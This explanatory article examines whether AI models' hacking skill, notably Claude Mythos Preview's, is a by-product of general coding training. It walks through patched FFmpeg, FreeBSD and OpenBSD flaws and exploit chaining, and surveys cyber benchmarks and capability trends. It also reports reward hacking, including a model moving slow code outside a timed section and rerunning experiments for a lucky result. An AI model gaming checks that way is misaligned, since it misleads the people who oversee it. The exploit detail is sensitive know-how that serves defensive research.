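# Offensive cyber skill as a by-product of general AI training

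## What does it mean to say that hacking skill emerged from general training?

General-purpose AI models are programs trained on very large collections of text and code, so that a single model can draft letters, solve equations and write software. By 2026 the most capable models could also find security flaws in real programs and write working attacks that exploit them. How they acquired this ability is disputed. If it requires deliberate training in attack, developers can choose to leave that training out, but if it comes with ordinary coding skill, every strong coding model will have it, whether or not its developer wants it to.

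The best-known statement on the question dates from 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it gave only to selected partners because of its skill at attacking software. In a technical post published that day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They added that the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), more briefly credits the model's strong coding and reasoning skills and does not mention what the company did or did not train for.

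The longer version contains two claims, one about intent and one about cause. The first is that nobody at Anthropic set out to train these skills into the model. The company is well placed to know this, and outsiders have little means of checking it. Knowing its own intentions helps the company much less with the second claim, because why a training run produced a particular skill is an empirical question, even for the people who ran it.

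### What counts as training a model for a skill

How much the word "explicitly" excludes depends on how developers make a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. The developer then refines it in post-training. They may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

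The most important form of reinforcement learning here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This process repeats over a great many tasks. It suits tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests.

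Breaking into software has the same property. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (Beren, 2026) calls it almost the perfect task for this method because judging whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, open-source software offers endless targets for practice, and developers already have the sealed environments in which they train coding agents. Beren suspects that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview this way, which would directly contradict the company's statement, but calls this highly speculative and claims no inside information.

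Security knowledge can therefore enter a model through the pre-training text, since the public web is full of vulnerability reports and tutorials. It can also enter by accident during post-training, for instance when a coding task involves fixing an unsafe line. Or the developer can build attack tasks and reward the model for solving them. Anthropic denies deliberate training of this last kind. The pre-training text could still have contained any amount of security material, and it evidently contained some. In the system card, the technical document that accompanied the model, Anthropic says the training data was a mix of public web content, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Carlini and colleagues also report in a footnote that when they asked the model to exploit certain known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs of those exploits.

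Some accounts of the launch left out this distinction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. *The Zero-Day Monster*, from the newsletter aicentral, attributes to Anthropic a statement that the skills arose "without any security-specific training". Both claims are stronger than what Anthropic wrote. A model that worked out exploitation from general programming knowledge, without ever seeing security material, would be much stranger than one that had read most of the public literature on exploitation and then became good enough at programming to use it.

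Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. A "general" improvement in code may therefore come from heavy training aimed at software engineering. The by-product claim is that skill trained for one purpose carried over to a related one.

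### Three meanings of "emergent"

People also use "emergent" in different senses, and the debate about Mythos Preview often mixes them. The word can mean that the skill was a by-product of training that wasn't aimed at it, that it appeared abruptly (weak in one model and strong in the next), or that nobody foresaw it. Six months before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) defined emergent abilities as skills that appear only once models grow large enough, and that the developer need not have been aiming for. That definition combines the by-product sense with something close to abruptness.

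A skill can be emergent in one of these senses without the others. Suppose a developer trains successive models to write better programs, and each one also explains other people's code a little better than the last. The skill at explaining is a by-product, but it grows gradually and any programmer would have predicted it. Competition mathematics is an example of a skill that was only abrupt. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues recount, reasoning systems specialised for mathematics reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Beren counts olympiad mathematics among the skills that rose steeply once developers built checkable training tasks for them, so the developers were working towards the jump. A skill can also be only unforeseen. Imagine that a developer trains a model on chess, hoping for a decent club player, and the model's rating rises gradually over many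 releases to grandmaster level. The developer trained the model for chess and the improvement was smooth, but nobody expected it to get that good.

Anthropic says plainly that the hacking skill is a by-product of general training. Carlini and colleagues also say it appeared abruptly, chiefly in exploit writing, at which the company's previous model had almost always failed. They do not claim the skill was unforeseen, and they write that it "should be no surprise" that language models are getting better at exploits. In October 2025, Anthropic had already called its models' success at hacking puzzles a by-product of building generally useful assistants.

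Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for another, and can even count against it. Beren treats the steep jump as a sign of deliberate training, arguing that sudden spikes in a single skill usually come from targeted data and practice tasks, while larger pre-training runs tend to bring broad, modest gains. Anyone who infers an untargeted origin from a sharp rise has to answer this objection.

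### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

"Hacking skill" covers several skills, including finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something it should not. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce a chosen effect, such as running the attacker's own code. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know of it, and an N-day once it is public but many machines still lack the fix.

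A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows what discovering a vulnerability involves. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the decoder splits each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of pixels. The table can only hold numbers up to 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". The counter that numbers the slices can go higher. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so a slice's number never matches that marker. In a specially made frame with 65,536 slices, one does, and the decoder then mistakes an empty position for a real neighbour and writes outside its allotted memory. The flaw had been exploitable in principle since 2010, and neither human reviewers nor automated testing had caught it. FFmpeg's maintainers have since fixed it.

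Finding this bug required reading the code carefully and understanding what it was supposed to do. The bug did not lead to an exploit. The stray write covers only a few bytes, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

Exploit development means turning such a foothold into a chosen effect, usually despite defences meant to prevent it. Modern operating systems, for example, place their core code at a random position in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory needs a second flaw that leaks an address to know where to write. Serious exploits therefore often chain several vulnerabilities. A model can be good at discovery and bad at exploit development, as Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* likewise separates Anthropic's claim about discovering vulnerabilities from its claim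 about exploiting them. The by-product explanation has to account for both skills, and it might fit one better than the other.

### The program around the model

A model on its own produces only text. To test code or attack a target, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and files and lets it act, see the result and act again. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold to search for zero-days. They placed the target program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off software environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a short instruction, essentially to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated the process. At the end, it either reported that it had found nothing or submitted a bug report with a demonstration.

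To make the search efficient, the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then work on different files, starting with the highest rated. A final copy reads each report and filters out trivial findings.

If a search succeeds only with an elaborate program full of expert security knowledge, the people who wrote the program deserve part of the credit. But this scaffold is only a one-paragraph instruction, so most of what the search finds must come from the model. That doesn't show which part of the model's training produced the skill.

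### How evaluators test the skill

The oldest common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a puzzle in which the solver breaks into a prepared target to obtain a hidden string. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic gave one of its models tasks that involved exploiting web applications, decoding cryptographic protocols, reverse engineering and surveying networks. Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges from four competitions, was a standard measure for some time. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran on each of ten attempts, and the company concluded that the set was no longer very informative about the strongest models.

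Benchmarks of known flaws are closer to real work. CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks from open-source projects. In each, the model gets a general description of a past vulnerability and must produce an input that triggers it. Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent with one try per task, against 67 per cent for Opus 4.6. These scores depend heavily on budget. Anthropic reports that its earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9 per cent under a limit of $2 per vulnerability, and 66.7 per cent with thirty tries at about $45 a task. CyberGym scores are comparable only if the number of tries and the spending limit match.

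A model tested on a known flaw may also be recalling the bug or its fix from pre-training. Carlini and colleagues therefore moved to searching for zero-days, which cannot have been in the training data as known bugs. Two months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code, with standard analysis tools but no special instructions. Many of these flaws are easy to confirm because a tool such as AddressSanitizer can detect when a program misuses its memory, so an imagined bug rarely passes this check.

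A zero-day search also has weaknesses as evidence. It gives a count of flaws found but no success rate, because nobody knows how many there were to find. Outsiders can examine few of the results until maintainers have issued fixes, and in April 2026 fewer than one per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were fully patched. Nor does a bug's novelty rule out that the model learned in training how to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues describe the model's exploitation techniques as well understood, even where the flaws and the combinations are new. Finding a zero-day therefore shows that the model has the skill, but not whether the skill came from general coding practice, security writing or practice at attacking systems.

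Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine separate hacking skills in one attack. A range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a multi-step attack, moving from machine to machine until it reaches a set goal, such as copying protected data. Outside testers tried Mythos Preview on private ranges with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which are common weaknesses in real organisations. Anthropic notes that the ranges lacked many features of real networks, including defensive tools.

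### Time horizons and capability indices

The by-product explanation ties hacking to general ability, so testing it requires a measure of general ability. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Evaluators record how long skilled people need for each task, then find the length at which the model's success rate falls to, say, 50 per cent. The model's own speed does not affect a task's length. For example, one Cybench challenge required the solver to extract malicious software from recorded network traffic and decrypt it. Anthropic estimated that this would take a skilled person at least an hour, so it counts as a task of an hour or more, although Claude finished it in 38 minutes. The required success rate also matters, because a model that completes long tasks half the time will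 complete only much shorter ones reliably. Bengio and colleagues reported that the systems of 2025 could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

The other measure is a capability index, which compresses many benchmark results into one number per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, does this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. In its common form, each model has an ability θ, each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness a, and the expected score is

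1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Fitting all the scores at once estimates θ, d and a, so models that took different tests can be compared on the same scale.

Anthropic computes its own version of the index from internal results, so its numbers are not comparable with Epoch AI's. It names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. That choice also matters for the by-product question, because an index built largely from coding tests will rise whenever coding improves. A close match between such an index and hacking skill would show a link with programming, but would be weaker evidence of a link with general intelligence.

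## How does skill at writing software become skill at breaking it?

Among people, programming and hacking have a good deal in common, as they must if training in programming can produce hacking skill. Daniel Votipka, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, interviewed 25 testers and hackers. Testers check software before its release, and hackers look for flaws in it afterwards. According to the summary of his talk at Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference, the two groups use similar processes but get different results mostly because their experience differs in breadth. A University of Maryland lecture on bug hunting lists the steps as gathering information, understanding the program, mapping the attack surface (the places where outsiders can feed it data), exploring, recognising a vulnerability and reporting it.

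### The programming skills inside the work

Finding a flaw in a program usually requires reading a lot of other people's code, which programmers also do whenever they join a project or repair an old one. A strong model can do this even without the source code. Carlini and colleagues gave programs to Mythos Preview as machine code only. The model reconstructed plausible source code, and they then had it search that code for flaws.

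The reader must also track which values each variable can take. A now-public flaw in the operating system FreeBSD was in its file server, which copied part of an incoming request into a space with room for 96 bytes. The only length check allowed up to 400 bytes, so up to 304 could spill into neighbouring memory. Spotting this takes the same arithmetic a programmer uses to make sure a loop stops at the end of a list.

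The next step is to guess which assumption might fail. Testers do this when they submit a form with an empty name or a date in the wrong century. Sometimes the guess depends on knowing what the program is for. Mythos Preview found several ways to get past a login without the password, and recognising these as flaws required understanding that a login function is meant to keep out unauthorised users.

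A guess about a flaw is of little use until someone runs the program to test it. If the expected failure doesn't appear, either the guess was wrong or the input never reached the faulty line, and the researcher steps through the program to find out which. This is ordinary debugging, except that the researcher hopes the program will fail.

A model can also search the same code many times, which few human reviewers would do. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes how Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in Linux. Heelan ran the same request 100 times, and eight of the runs identified the flaw.

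Designers of coding tests noticed early that programming and hacking require similar skills. *InterCode* (2023), a benchmark in which models write code, run it and react to the result, added 100 CTF challenges as one more kind of coding task. To solve them, a model had to know several programming languages, split a goal into smaller problems, plan several steps ahead and change strategy when a plan failed, as it would in a long programming job.

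### How Anthropic set up the search

Carlini and colleagues used a scaffold close to an ordinary programming environment. They ran Mythos Preview in Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to programmers for writing and repairing software. Their one-paragraph request did not specify a method, and the model could read and run the target software, insert debugging code, or start a debugger.

The model's ratings of the files map the attack surface. A file rated 1 might only define constants, while a file rated 5 might read raw data from the internet or check users' logins. Giving each copy of the model its own file makes hundreds of copies less likely to report the same bug. The final check discards real flaws that would affect almost nobody. Staff at software companies do similar work when they decide which code needs careful review and which bug reports deserve attention.

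Heelan had used his security knowledge to narrow the search for o3. He told it which type of flaw to look for, described the relevant part of Linux and explained what an attacker would be able to do. The request to Mythos Preview contained essentially none of this, so the model had to narrow the search itself.

### Why a crash is as good as a failed test

Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of the code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. AddressSanitizer, a tool for detecting memory flaws, adds checks to a program's memory accesses during compilation and stops the program with a report when an access is invalid. Both give a model quick, clear feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A model that has learned to revise its code until the tests pass can use the same loop to revise an input until a program crashes.

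Crash reports and unit tests are similar enough that developers can use both as rewards in training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning in which the model must trigger a specified bug. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the checking program compares the type and location of the error with those in the original crash report. Xiaomi's developers rejected a language model as the judge because its judgments of the same input varied between runs. Because this training deliberately targets security, it isn't evidence for the by-product explanation, but it does show that a crash report can easily replace a unit test as the source of reward.

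When Anthropic sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, all 112 were real. But when an input doesn't cause a crash, that shows only that the input did no harm, so AddressSanitizer doesn't reveal what the search has missed.

Many flaws don't trigger a detector. When a login page admits the wrong person, for example, the program runs normally and accesses no forbidden memory. Carlini and colleagues say that for such flaws they lose their near-perfect way to check the model's reports. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a blog post from the Austrian university JKU, says that current language models seem to work best where a deterministic verifier exists. By that reasoning, coding practice should help most with memory flaws, and claims about other kinds of flaw need more human checking.

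### A worked example: the OpenBSD bug

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. The flaw let anyone who could reach an affected machine over TCP crash it.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. If some bytes get lost, the receiver can acknowledge a later range separately, so the sender resends only the gap. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps, which it calls holes. When an acknowledgement arrives, the code goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any hole the new range covers. If the range starts above the highest byte acknowledged so far, there must be a gap in between, and the code attaches a new hole to the last one on the list.

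Suppose the list contains a single hole, starting at byte 2, and the highest acknowledged byte is 5. To delete the whole hole, a range must start at 2 or below. To add a new hole, it must start above 5. A range that did both would make the code delete the only hole and then try to attach a new one to it, which would write through an empty pointer and crash the machine. The programmers assumed this was impossible because no number is both 2 or below and above 5. The original code, visible in the patch from OpenBSD (2026), includes a comment that the last hole is "not NULL", meaning that it exists.

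The seemingly impossible case can occur because of how computers store numbers. TCP's byte counter has 32 bits and starts again at 0 after reaching its maximum, so the code can't simply check which of two numbers is larger. Instead, OpenBSD subtracts one from the other and checks the sign of the result.

A four-bit counter shows the effect with smaller numbers. It runs from 0 to 15 and then starts again at 0. When the computer reads a four-bit result as a signed number, 0 to 7 keep their values and 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1. Just after the counter restarts, byte 1 comes shortly after byte 15. The subtraction 1 − 15 gives −14, which wraps around to 2, and because 2 is positive, the computer correctly treats byte 1 as later. This method is reliable as long as the two bytes are fewer than 8 steps apart on the counter, and real 32-bit traffic always stays within the equivalent limit.

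Now suppose that a range starts at 10:

- 10 − 2 = 8, which the computer reads as −8, so 10 counts as below 2.
- 10 − 5 = 5, which is positive, so 10 counts as above 5.

Both conditions hold, so the code deletes the hole and then tries to add to it. Carlini and colleagues write that both comparisons overflow, but only the first subtraction wraps around here, which is enough to satisfy both conditions.

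A range could start that far away because the code checked that the end of the range was among the bytes sent but never checked the start. This second oversight, which appears older, is harmless on its own, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. The patch adds the missing check. In the example, if 2 is the oldest unacknowledged byte, the new check rejects a start of 10 because 10 counts as below 2. The patch also makes the code confirm that a last hole exists before attaching anything to it.

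To find this flaw, the model had to understand what the list was for, follow a value through several comparisons, and connect a missing check in one place with an unsafe assumption in another. None of that is specific to hacking. It also helps to know that integers can wrap around, a problem that security writers discuss at length but that programmers have to know about too. *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article from the German technology news site Heise, notes that OpenBSD fixed the bug with three lines of code and filed the patch as a reliability fix, and questions whether the bug was as dramatic as the headlines suggested.

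Finding the bug also took many runs. Anthropic ran its scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

### What patching and exploiting have in common

Fixing the OpenBSD flaw and attacking it begin with the same work. A maintainer has to locate the faulty code and work out which ranges cause the crash. To confirm the diagnosis, the maintainer sends one of those ranges to the unpatched version, and an attacker would send the same input to crash it. Carlini and colleagues argue that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

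A published patch can help attackers because it shows where the old code was wrong. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for known Linux flaws starting from little more than a flaw's public identifier and the change that fixed it. Working out what a code change fixed is a normal part of code review. Attempting an exploit can also help defenders, as it did with the FreeBSD flaw by showing how urgent the flaw was. Anthropic's researchers might have expected from reading the source that a standard defence would stop the attack, and only the attempt revealed that the defence was missing at that point.

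The skills needed to patch software and to exploit it overlap almost completely when the attacker only wants to cause a crash, but much less when the attacker wants to take control of the machine. Opus 4.6 was much weaker at exploiting than at patching, which would be hard to explain if both always took the same skills.

### What exploit development adds

The defence missing in FreeBSD was the stack canary, a secret value that the compiler places next to a block of memory. Data that overflows the block also overwrites the canary, and the program stops if the canary has changed. FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions that contained arrays of characters. The vulnerable function stored its data in an array of integers, so it had no canary. Someone could understand the bug perfectly and still not know this, because it depends on how the compiler behaves.

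FreeBSD also doesn't load its core code at a random address, so an attacker could predict where to find useful code to reuse. The remaining obstacle was that the finished attack was more than five times too long for the memory available, so Mythos Preview delivered it in stages.

Mythos Preview often failed against Linux, which has more defences. It found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. It succeeded when it already had an ordinary user's access to the machine and could combine flaws to gain full control. In one case it used one flaw to learn where the kernel's code was in memory, another to read an important data structure, and a third to write into memory that the system had already released. It also had to get the right object into that memory before the write happened. Each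 step depended on the one before, as in any long programming task, but a single wrong assumption about the memory layout would have made the whole attack fail.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows where models tend to get stuck on ExploitBench, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The benchmark uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and must write an exploit. The benchmark scores 16 separate capabilities along the way.

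All the tested models could trigger the flaws, which is close to the routine programming task of writing a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress turning the flaws into exploit primitives, which are building blocks such as the ability to read or write memory at a chosen address. The next barrier was V8's sandbox, which separates a web page's objects from the rest of the program's memory. Mythos Preview was the only tested model that could reliably escape it.

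Some of the extra knowledge is specific to security, but much of it is what engineers need to write compilers and operating systems. Patience with complicated plans also matters. Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of ExploitBench, had once discussed a possible attack on a V8 flaw with another specialist, but they dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, and Lee says there was no public information on the technique. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, argues that defences that only make an attack tedious are useless against agents, which can keep improving an exploit on their own. Carlini and colleagues agree that such defences may become much weaker, but they expect hard barriers, such as random memory addresses, to remain important.

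### What the model has read

Much of what an attacker needs to know beyond programming is publicly available. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay from March 2026, Thomas Ptacek argues that before anyone gives it a task, a frontier model contains the documented classes of bug, the known ways to exploit a stray memory write, and an enormous number of connections between pieces of source code. Willison (2026) summarizes Ptacek's explanation as a combination of "baked-in knowledge, pattern matching ability and brute force".

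Happe suggests that the form of this writing matters as well as its content. Published walkthroughs of CTF challenges show each step of an attack, with the author's reasoning, the commands and the tools' output. Developers train agents on records with much the same structure. Happe also cites a 2024 experiment in which models could solve challenges when blog posts and walkthroughs covered similar ones well.

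He calls his explanation speculative and limits it to penetration testers, who mostly apply known attacks to similar networks. The explanation fits the use of known techniques better than the discovery of the OpenBSD flaw, for which the model had no walkthrough. Reading can't fully explain exploit writing either, because Opus 4.6 had presumably read much of the same public material as Mythos Preview and still failed at most exploits. Most likely, a model learns from security writing what kinds of flaw and technique exist, and its skill with programs determines whether it can apply them to code it has never seen.

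### When coding practice fails to carry over

Training on software engineering doesn't always help with security. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of small open models trained for software engineering, on three sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) security challenges. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7 per cent on average, compared with 23.2 per cent for a general-purpose model of the same size. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none. The paper concludes that skill at debugging and completing code does not transfer to security, and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) makes the same claim.

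The comparison is weaker than that conclusion suggests. SWE-agent-LM started from a model specialised in coding, not from the general-purpose model in the comparison, so the gap can't be attributed to the software-engineering training alone. The smaller version also had trouble following instructions, a sign that its training had been too narrow, and a model that can't follow instructions will fail at most tasks. Still, the result shows that coding practice doesn't always make a model better at hacking.

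*unix-ctf* (2026) found some transfer from a different kind of practice. It used reinforcement learning to train a small model on puzzles about operating a Unix system, then tested the model on the InterCode challenges. After training, the model solved 6 of 15 forensics challenges, up from 1, and 7 of 27 reverse engineering challenges, up from 4. In binary exploitation, the category closest to exploit development, it solved 1 of 4 both before and after. The newly solved challenges tended to need several steps in sequence, such as filtering recorded network traffic and then extracting hidden data from it. These numbers are small, and the training puzzles already resembled CTFs. In another version of the experiment, the model solved some new multi-step challenges but failed as many simple ones that it had solved before.

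### Does training reward the search for loopholes?

The machine-learning researcher uberdavid offers a more speculative explanation in the blog post *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*. If the program that checks a model's work during reinforcement learning has a gap, the model can earn the reward by exploiting the gap instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The model has to work out what the environment's designers assumed and find an action that breaks the assumption. uberdavid considers this the same pattern of thought as finding a zero-day. If so, a developer who trained a model heavily in flawed coding environments would unintentionally give it practice at attacking systems.

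The post takes its examples from the Mythos Preview system card. In a task that measured a program's speed, the model moved the slow computation into a function that ran outside the timed section. The timer covered less than its designers believed, much as OpenBSD's check covered only one end of a range. Another example fits less well because it took persistence but little understanding of the program. The model ran 160 further experiments, most with identical code, to try for a lucky measurement.

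uberdavid calls the argument "informed speculation" and points out that Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained the model. The examples also have a simpler explanation. A model that reads programs well will notice gaps in a test environment and flaws in an operating system, even if neither skill taught it the other. The post further suggests that the training changed the character the model adopts, making it the kind of agent that exploits systems. A change of character might make a model more inclined to look for flaws, but it wouldn't teach the model how an operating system arranges its memory.

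Coding environments do have such gaps. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with reinforcement learning, reports that its model looked up the official fix in a project's version history and copied finished code from leftover build folders. The developers then removed these materials and protected the test files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning took shortcuts substantially more often than a closely related model on the same tasks. However, how often a model takes shortcuts does not measure its ability to find vulnerabilities. Copying an answer from a folder also takes far less skill than working out the OpenBSD flaw.

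Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the conjecture. The closest design comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which trained models on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could earn the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. A control group trained in a version of the environment with these loopholes closed. The paper studied whether reward hacking leads to misaligned behaviour and did not measure skill at breaking software. Testing both groups on vulnerability discovery would nearly settle the question, if the loopholes were subtle enough to require real analysis of the program.

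## What evidence points to general training as the cause?

Without a direct experiment, the case that general training causes hacking skill rests on developers' statements, trends over time and comparisons between models. Four other explanations could account for much of this evidence. The developer may have trained the model on security tasks without saying so, the model may remember flaws and solutions from its training text, the scaffold may have improved, or the testers may have allowed the model more tokens (the short pieces of text in which a model reads and writes).

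### What developers disclose

Anthropic has not published the training tasks for Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't check its statement about them. The statement is still some evidence, because employees could contradict it if it were false.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company trained this coding model on real programming work such as proposing changes to a program, reviewing code and building user interfaces. It trained the underlying reasoning model on tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine, computer use "and more". None of the listed tasks is an attack task, but "and more" could cover many others. OpenAI also generated examples involving malware to teach the model to refuse requests for it. A developer can therefore say truthfully that it never trained a model to attack software, even if the training included material about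 malware.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that this coding model, released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. If that is right, OpenAI's earlier models learned to find vulnerabilities without such training, which makes them better evidence for the by-product explanation than any later model.

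### Do hacking and programming improve at the same rate?

If hacking skill comes from general training, it should grow about as fast as programming skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared the two using leading models' time horizons. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI's cyber tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks.

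AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI compares this trend with data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. By AISI's reading, those horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or grown about sevenfold a year.

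How well the two rates match depends on the period measured. The 4.7-month figure covers models since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The eight-month figure in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes from a series that starts in early 2023, and AISI called it an upper bound. Part of the apparent acceleration may reflect the later starting date.

AISI uses a simple scaffold and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, so elaborate scaffolds and growing token budgets can't account for the trend. The main weakness is the small amount of data. The February estimate is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite can't measure the upper limit of that model's ability.

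Even if programming and attack skills grew at exactly the same rate, that would not establish the cause. Two skills can grow in parallel because one produces the other, because both depend on something else, such as a larger base model, or because developers train each of them harder every year. Only the last possibility contradicts the by-product explanation, and it would produce the same curves, since a company that trained on more tasks of both kinds would see both time horizons lengthen.

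It would be more informative to know whether models that jump ahead of the trend in one skill, hacking or programming, also do so in the other. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both landed well above AISI's cyber trend. Adding Mythos Preview to the METR data shortens the software doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 to 4 months. The model may therefore have gained more in hacking than in programming, which would mean that something besides coding practice contributed. But one model can't move a fitted curve very far, so the small change is only weak evidence.

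AISI also cites METR research suggesting that time horizons have lengthened in mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming. Growth in several fields at once makes a shared cause more plausible. However, developers can also train models specifically for mathematics and competitive programming.

### Do generally stronger models also hack better?

Another approach is to compare many models and check whether those with the highest general scores also have the highest security scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index and its security version, Cyber-ECI, provide both kinds of score, but they can't show whether the two kinds of skill grow at the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the calculation first estimates each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from a joint fit that includes 34 extra cyber benchmarks. It then holds those values fixed and estimates each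 model's ability again from its cyber scores alone. Finally, it puts the results on a scale that rises at the same overall pace as the general index, so the two indices will show similar long-term growth whatever the real rates are.

An individual model's Cyber-ECI can still be compared with its general score. A model with a Cyber-ECI of 160 and a general score of 155, for example, does better on security tests than on others. The early version of Mythos Preview can't be compared this way because it has a Cyber-ECI but no general score. Epoch AI doesn't report a correlation between the two indices, but others could calculate one using the processed cyber results it publishes. They would have to compare models from about the same date, because newer models tend to score higher on almost everything.

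General ability appears to carry over to widely documented security knowledge. *CyberCertBench* (2026) compared 11 models on six tests of security knowledge, and large proprietary models scored highest. On general computer security, the best models had perfect or near-perfect scores. On ISA/IEC 62443, a specialised standard for industrial systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81 per cent, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower. No model passed a test on one vendor's products and procedures, where the best score was 62.4 per cent. So a generally stronger model doesn't always know more about a narrow part of the field. Knowing a standard also doesn't mean a model can break into a program.

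Correlations from samples this small would be imprecise. With 11 models, a measured correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. Testers may also run different versions of the same benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models, gives SecBench as an example. SecBench reportedly has 47,910 questions, but its creators have released only 3,000, and the audit could score only the 661 multiple-choice questions in English, less than two per cent of the total.

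### What happened with OpenAI's coding models

OpenAI's coding models seem to offer a closer comparison because they belong to the same family as its general models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. If three months of work on a coding model produced that gain, the by-product explanation would look strong.

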